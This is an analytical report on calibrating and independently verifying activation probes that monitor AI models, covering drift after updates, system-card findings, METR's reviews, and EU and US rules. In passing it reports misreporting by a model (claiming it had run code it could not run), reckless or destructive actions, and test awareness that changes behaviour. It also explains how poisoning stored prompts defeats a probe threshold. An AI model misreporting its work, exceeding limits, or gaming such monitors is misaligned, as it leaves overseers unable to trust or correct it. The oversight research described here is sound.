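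A published anchor set would come closer to a set of reference blocks than anything else available. Transferred probes kept, on average, 85% of their above-chance AUROC for detecting unsafe replies and 88% for predicting whether a maths solution would be correct. Some transfers failed completely, however. On the maths task, the transferred probe scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model reached about 0.78, so the information was present in the model. Losses were also larger at low false-positive rates, which matter most for a pass-or-fail limit.

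An assessor can't detect such a failure without labelled cases for the new model, and a laboratory that has those could train a probe directly on that model. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) supports this approach. Probes transferred between two small models worked reasonably well except on computer code and language identification, and retraining on the second model restored performance. Retraining by a common recipe looks like the better default for a standard, with a transferred probe as a cross-check. Comparisons between architectures would then use error rates on the same reference set, not raw scores.

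### After an update

A calibration may not last even on one model. For *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, froze the probes, and tested them again after routine changes to the models. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, caused a drop that large in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for private information degraded most, and probes for whether a model would refuse a request degraded least. A company that fine-tunes its recruitment tool on last year's applications should expect to recalibrate.

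The AUROC can also stay almost the same while the calibration fails. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the thresholds of harmful-prompt probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. It at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one, while the AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. Most of the large increases came from turning a raw model into a chat model, which is a bigger change than many updates. The large decrease came from an ordinary new release of a Mistral chat model, which made the probe too lenient and cut the share of harmful prompts it caught from 74% to 37%.

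A shift in all the scores explains how this can happen. If harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the false-positive rate at threshold $T$ is

$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

If the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean score for harmless prompts, the false positive rate is 1%. An update that raises every score by one standard deviation doesn't change the ranking, but it leaves the threshold only 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean, which raises the rate to about 9%. Shire and Kim built a check on this that needs only stored harmless prompts. In their first set of models, it flagged 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved and cleared 90% of the others.

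To make the repair, the laboratory runs the stored harmless prompts through the new version and moves the threshold until the probe again flags 1% of them. In the first set of models, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The laboratory still needs labelled harmful cases to measure recall. Duan also repaired every failed probe in a targeted test by mapping the new activations back onto the old ones, without labels. But a repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70, which is too low a bar for a calibration.

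The stored prompts also need protection, much as factories lock away their reference blocks. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. If someone slips in ten harmful prompts with very high scores, the threshold rises to the level of those scores. Shire and Kim found that the probe then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

### What the metrology institutes offer

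The Swiss institute METAS has gone furthest towards a testing scheme. In *Metrological AI Reliability Verification*, Zeuner and Couvreur (2025) start from the problem of updates. Buyers of ordinary equipment can assume it keeps its warranted properties, they write, but AI applications may change their behaviour soon after they enter service, so somebody has to control the equivalent of instrument drift. Their scheme has 15 testing steps, covering the operating environment, the AI's behaviour and the user's competence in each of five phases from design to disposal.

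Zeuner and Couvreur don't want to wait for standards, which they consider too slow for AI. In their scheme, whoever commissions the test would supply a list of requirements, and an accredited body would check the application against it. A provider could use such a scheme for a probe straight away. But manufacturers may specify their own interpretation of the properties, so two probes could pass against different lists. The scheme was still under development in September 2025, and its first intended use is AI within measuring instruments.

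Germany's PTB runs TraCIM, a service that supplies test data for checking software that evaluates measurements. For example, a user's program might fit a circle to a set of points, and PTB would compare the answer with a reference result. Zeuner and Couvreur suggest that their scheme might benefit from TraCIM. The format would suit probes well, since an institute could send out transcripts, keep the labels and return a verdict. But nobody can calculate whether a model believes its own statement in the way that mathematicians can calculate the right circle to any accuracy they like.

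*A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), from Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), makes measurement the last of three layers, after risk analysis and software engineering, and discusses metrics for explainability, privacy and fairness. Duncan, also at NPL, proposes "quality-assured benchmark datasets" that companies could use to test their systems, and points out that the institutes have no commercial stake in the outcome. Such a dataset would serve as the second link of the chain. None of these three institutes' projects yet supplies a reference value for an internal metric.

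### Would a shared protocol be enough?

Some people would accept less than a full calibration chain. Zabolotnii and colleagues, writing about clinical AI, treat evaluation as calibration. Reference cases act as the standards, periodic re-evaluation is the recalibration, and monitoring in use is used to detect drift. By this reasoning, a regulator needs a shared protocol and a shared set of cases, and searching for anything deeper would only delay useful comparisons. Hardness testing supports the argument, as does the EU's AI Act, which doesn't require a calibration chain.

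Much of this disagreement is about terminology. A procedure or a standard can be the reference, so a shared protocol and reference set would themselves provide traceability if laboratories documented each comparison and stated its uncertainty. This adds paperwork, but most of the figures come from experiments a careful laboratory would run anyway. It would be a mistake to demand a link to a natural unit of deception, because no such unit exists.

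Commutability is harder to give up. One pair of the gluten tests agreed less after using the shared material. A protocol and reference set are enough to support a statement in a technical file such as "this probe catches 94% of the contextual falsehoods in the reference set, on this version of the model". They would also let an assessor compare two providers' probes on that task. A legal limit on the share of false reasons, however, concerns the reasons a tool writes for real applicants. Before setting one, a regulator would need evidence from real cases, investigated by people, that probes which agree on the reference set also agree on those reasons.

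## Who takes the measurement, and what independent testing would need

The people who take internal measurements are usually those who would benefit from a good result. The recruitment company chose its own probe, threshold and test cases, and it wants the probe to flag few of the tool's reasons. The developers of the largest language models are in the same position. They publish their findings in system cards, the long reports that accompany new models, and hardly anyone outside these companies has the access needed to repeat the internal measurements.

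### What developers publish

The clearest examples come from Anthropic, whose *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two sets of safeguards) describes a search for thoughts the model had not written down. An investigator built on Claude read transcripts using a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into English. Claude then sorted the investigator's findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

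In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version "wins decisively" in its runs, though it had no way to run code. At those words, the autoencoder's explanations described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". A careful reader could have caught this falsehood from the transcript alone, so the internal reading agrees with evidence anyone can check. In another pattern, the model reasons at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the readings suggest it had already decided. This is harder to confirm because an outsider has only the explanation to rely on, and Denamganaï's experiment gives some reason to doubt the details of such explanations.

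Anthropic saw no sign of significant misalignment in any of this. The card doesn't report how often each pattern occurred, and a rate would have meant little, because the pipeline ran on transcripts that Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The activations also came from an early snapshot of the model, not the released version. The card's behavioural audit is more statistically careful, averaging scores over about 4,100 investigations per model and giving 95% confidence intervals.

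A summary can also turn internal readings into strong claims. In its June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware these actions are transgressive. A lawyer might read that as a finding of knowledge, but a method with no published error rate is weak support for such a finding.

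By November, Anthropic was publishing the share of transcripts in which awareness of a test affects a choice. The rates in cheema are 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Whether the latest rise, from 36% to 43%, is real depends on the number of transcripts. With 200 per model, the seven-point gap would have a standard error of 4.9 points and could easily be chance. With 4,000, the standard error would be 1.1 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

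A large sample would not show how often the judge model is wrong. If the judge gave a score of 6 or more to one in five transcripts in which the tested model had noticed nothing, a model that never noticed a test would still have a measured rate of 20%. Anthropic could estimate this error rate by running the pipeline on transcripts from ordinary use, where there is no test to notice.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of unofficial notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an earlier measurement of the same property. That measurement found awareness in the activations but not in the text in 6.5% of conversational turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. The 6.5% is not comparable to the 43%, because the first is a share of turns and the second is a share of whole transcripts in which awareness also affected a choice. The table's first row follows the notes, and its last row follows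 cheema's account.

| Model | Internal measurement | Method | Threshold | Error rate | Uncertainty | Outside replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unspoken test awareness, 6.5% of turns | Outline | Not in the notes | Not in the notes | Not in the notes | Not in the notes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Patterns of unwritten reasoning, no rates | Outline | Five-point rating, no cut-off | None | None | None reported |
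| Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Test awareness that affects a choice, 36% and 43% of transcripts | Outline | 6 out of 10 | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't seem to publish comparable figures in their system cards, although both do interpretability research. Anthropic's gaps are visible because it publishes more, so it would be unfair to conclude that its measurements are worse than its competitors'.

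Outsiders can already repeat part of the method. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, released their training code and trained autoencoders for popular open models. But both halves of an autoencoder start as copies of the model under study, so nobody can build one for Claude without Claude's weights. A laboratory without those weights could test how reliable the method is on open models, but it could not check the 43% figure.

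### What METR was able to check

METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has come closest of any outside body to checking a developer's safety claims. In October, its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that claim on eight smaller ones. Part of the argument is that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely given the company's own alignment assessment, the part of a system card where the internal measurements appear. The report lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes.

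METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had been shown to work. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The argument from limited capabilities will stop holding as models improve, and evidence about what a model represents internally is one of the few things that could replace it.

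The reviewers read an internal version of the report. It included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers know that the withheld examples count against the monitoring, but they can't assess them. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say none of their conclusions changed during the company's review.

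METR based its review solely on that internal report, so it did not repeat any measurement. Reading a document can expose a gap in an argument but would rarely expose a wrong threshold. Cooney and colleagues found the error in an earlier deception probe's threshold because the probe's makers had released the code.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what more access can change. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for it. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the risk report on this point. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the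 private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

The same thing could happen to a probe result, although that figure has nothing to do with activations. "Less than 2" and "1.97, possibly more" are both true, but only the second shows how close the result is to the limit. A regulator who receives a developer's summary of an internal metric should ask for the number and its uncertainty as well as the verdict.

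METR's access has since grown. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The report says they also have company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analyses. Google, Meta and OpenAI have given METR less permanent access. They joined Anthropic in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

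*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a month before Anthropic's announcement, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where such ties would generally disqualify an auditor.

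The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because evaluators who are invited in have no right of access, however much goodwill there is. The point about closeness can be partly answered. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because companies' claims are too imprecise to verify and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

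Cotra mentions a METR investigation that came with an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code. That may be enough for most readers, but a second laboratory trying to reproduce a probe's result would need the exact wording of the follow-up question, because changing it can change the result.

### What a tester has to be given

An independent tester needs the right model, sufficient access to its internals, time and computing power, and terms that protect secrets without hiding results. METR's pre-release tests of new Claude models show how far ordinary practice is from this. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access through an API for ten business days. It used five tasks, focused on how the model might speed up AI research, and did not try to assess alignment. The agreement was unpaid. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on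 the final text.

That access may suit a test of ability, but it would not let anyone train a probe. The version tested is also a problem. METR (2026) published its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day of the model's release, but the observations date from 23 September and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". A few weeks of further training may not matter much for a broad judgment of ability, but it can matter a great deal for a probe with a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim saw one false-positive rate rise from 1% to 15% between public versions of a model.

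A tester can guard against this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file of weights. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. If the developer publishes the fingerprint of the model it sells and the tester computes the same one, the tester has the same weights. The system prompt and the software that runs the model would need fingerprints as well.

The amount of data is manageable. Suppose a model has 8,000 two-byte activations per token at each layer. A probe that reads one token at six layers needs 96 kilobytes per conversation, or about one gigabyte for 10,000 conversations. If each conversation is 500 tokens long and the probe reads every token, the total is 480 gigabytes, which fits on one disk. Running the model is the expensive part, because the largest models need a rack of specialised chips.

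Developers have good reasons to limit access to a model's weights and activations. Anyone who copies the weights can use the model and could remove its safeguards. Activations reveal less, but a large collection of them could help a competitor train an imitation, and activations from real conversations may contain personal data. Testers also need to keep their test cases secret, because a developer who sees them can train on them. Four arrangements divide these risks differently.

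| Arrangement | What the tester can verify | What the tester takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Outputs; also the "No"/"Yes" comparison, if the API returns token probabilities | Every internal reading |
| API that returns activations | A probe's recall and false positives; effects of retraining, wording and the layers on offer | That the activations come from the version on sale |
| Work at the developer's site | All of the above, the effects of changing activations, and the company's own records | That the company shows everything relevant and keeps the door open |
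| Sequestered testbed | All measurements on the delivered weights, with test cases the developer has never seen | That the delivered weights are the ones in service, unless fingerprints match |

An API that returns activations seems the best compromise for routine work. The laboratory trains its own probe, and the weights never leave the developer's computers. But the developer sees every prompt, so test cases are secret only until they are first used. The laboratory also can't easily prove that the activations are genuine. Comparing the API's replies with those of the public product would catch a crude substitution but not a careful one.

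Some tests require changing the model as well as reading its activations. Weakening a model's internal signal of test awareness, for example, requires modifying the activations. Finding out whether a probe catches trained lies in a particular model requires training a copy of that model to lie. Such a copy, known as a model organism, would be a much better reference than one built from a small open model, but making it requires access to the weights. The developer could train the copy on the tester's instructions, but the tester would then depend on the developer for both the reference and the model.

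On-site work allows all of this and also lets the tester see what no test would show, such as which probes the company tried and abandoned, but it leaves the tester dependent on the company. In a sequestered testbed, a neutral body holds the weights on isolated machines, and neither the developer nor the tester sees the other's secrets. NIST's AITE programme applies a similar principle to test data. For a pass-or-fail decision, the testbed seems worth its cost, because it is the only one of the four arrangements in which the developer controls neither the machines nor the test cases.

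If the recruitment company rents its language model from another firm instead of using an open one, it has no access to the activations, so it can't read them or show them to anyone. Article 25 of the AI Act requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Since the Act doesn't require internal metrics, a supplier could reasonably refuse to include access to activations.

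### What EU authorities can demand

Article 92 lets the European Commission test general-purpose models without an invitation. If the documents it has requested from a provider are insufficient, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate the model to check whether the provider complies with the Act. It may also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

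The access may be "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article mentions neither activations nor weights. An interface that returns activations would fit easily within "further appropriate technical means", but it is less clear that a request for a copy of the weights would. Source code describes how to train and run a model, and training produces the weights, so a provider could argue that "source code" doesn't include them. The word "appropriate" could also lead to a dispute over whether the Commission could have learned enough from outputs.

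Article 92 requires the Commission to adopt implementing acts that set out the detailed arrangements for evaluations, including how it selects and involves outside experts. For internal metrics to be usable in an investigation, these acts would have to settle who holds the weights, how the parties confirm the model version, and whether an expert may alter activations or train a copy. Before requesting access, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing. That would be a good time to ask for the missing columns in the table of system cards.

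The Act is more explicit about high-risk systems. Under Annex VII, a notified body can obtain access to "the training and trained models", including their relevant parameters, but only after exhausting all other reasonable means of verifying conformity. Here "parameters" almost certainly means weights. In practice, though, most providers in the recruitment company's position never deal with a notified body.

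A market surveillance authority investigating the recruitment tool might need information about the underlying language model, which another company developed. If it can't get that information despite making every appropriate effort, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office to enforce access. The authority would still need a laboratory able to analyze the model's activations.

### What accreditation would demand of a laboratory

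ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, sends assessors to check that a laboratory meets it. Accreditation covers only the particular tests listed in its scope, so accreditation for measuring hardness does not cover measuring acidity.

The standard requires a laboratory to validate any method it has developed itself, as extensively as the intended use demands. If it changes a validated method in a way that affects the results, it has to validate the method again. For probes, the amount of validation needed depends on what counts as the method. If each trained probe is a separate method, every new model needs a full validation. If the method is instead the procedure for building probes, the laboratory could validate that procedure on several models and then do a shorter check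 on each new one. In *Telling FIBS*, the best type of probe on one model was the worst on another, which suggests that even the shorter check would have to be fairly extensive.

Laboratories must also evaluate measurement uncertainty. If a test method rules out a rigorous evaluation, the standard accepts an estimate based on theory or practical experience, so the unmeasured shift from test to use would not by itself block accreditation. The lack of a physical unit would not block it either, because where traceability to the international system of units isn't technically possible, a laboratory may refer its results to certified reference materials, agreed methods or consensus standards. The obstacle is that nobody has yet certified or agreed on any of these for internal metrics.

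Then there are comparisons with other laboratories, where they are available and appropriate. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same item to several laboratories and compares their results with a reference value. One common score is

$$E_n=\frac{x-X}{\sqrt{U_x^2+U_X^2}}$$

where $x$ is the laboratory's result, $X$ is the reference value, and $U_x$ and $U_X$ are their expanded uncertainties. A score between −1 and 1 is satisfactory.

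Suppose the organiser sends out one of AISI's model organisms, for which a reference laboratory has found a recall of 0.95 ± 0.02. A laboratory that reports 0.91 ± 0.043 scores −0.84 and passes. If it had counted only the uncertainty from its test items and reported 0.91 ± 0.021, it would score −1.38 and fail. Leaving sources of uncertainty out of the budget therefore makes a laboratory more likely to fail on this score, whereas it makes a pass mark with a guard band easier to meet.

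A laboratory could cheat in the other direction by claiming a huge uncertainty. A result of 0.75 ± 0.25 scores −0.80, which passes easily even though the measurement is too uncertain to be useful. Organisers can prevent this with a second score, $z$, which divides the difference by a standard deviation that they fix in advance. If that standard deviation is 0.022, the result of 0.75 scores −9.1, far outside the usual limits of ±2, while the result of 0.91 scores −1.8.

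Such a test would be fairly cheap to start, since the organisms are public and each laboratory could run them on its own machines. The first rounds would probably go badly, but even a poor round would provide a figure for reproducibility, which nobody has yet measured.

No laboratory seems to be accredited yet to measure a model's internals. The most similar laboratories are those that test the security of IT products under the Common Criteria scheme. They are accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, and for the more demanding evaluations they examine a product's source code under strict confidentiality. This is a useful precedent for giving testers access to a model's internals, although a security evaluation ends in an expert judgment more often than in a number with an uncertainty. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 is no substitute, because it covers how an organisation manages AI, and its auditors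 don't test models.

Accreditation would not settle the argument about METR's independence either. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to identify and address risks to its impartiality, including those arising from its relationships, but it doesn't require separate ownership. A developer's own laboratory could in principle be accredited, so lawmakers who want an outside laboratory to do the testing must require it explicitly.

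### The American states as a second route

US state law may produce evidence before European standards do. It mainly requires developers to publish their plans and then holds them to those plans. Anthropic already uses a single compliance framework for California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, according to its card for Mythos 5.1, so a measurement made for one could serve both.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the developers of the most powerful models. The larger ones must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to do so. When they release a new model, they must summarise the assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require an audit, and a developer could comply by reporting that no outside evaluators took part.

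Two other provisions of SB 53 could still bring internal metrics into a dispute. One prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer wrote that it had found no sign of deception while its own deception probes regularly fired, the probe results would be obvious evidence, whatever their quality. The developer could defend itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it would then have to explain why it discounted the probes.

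The other provision requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. People want deception probes to answer questions like whether an agent deceived its developer or just made a mistake. At the false-positive rates published so far, most alarms in ordinary traffic would be false, so an alarm is a reason to investigate but is not in itself an incident.

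New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline leaves less time to check whether an alarm is real. New York does not require an annual independent audit either.

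Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so. Audits under laws of this kind normally test whether a company has followed its own published framework, so how much an auditor can find out depends on the framework's wording. If the framework says only "We use interpretability where appropriate", an auditor has almost nothing to check. An auditor could check a commitment such as "Before release, we run this probe on the final weights, with this threshold, and delay the release if it flags more than 1% of these transcripts", because it specifies the model version, the procedure and the limit.

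Even then, an auditor would mostly confirm that the developer ran the probe and acted on the result. A laboratory would have to test whether the probe detects anything. An Illinois auditor could bring in such a laboratory, if one exists by 2028 and the developer gives it more access than an ordinary API provides.
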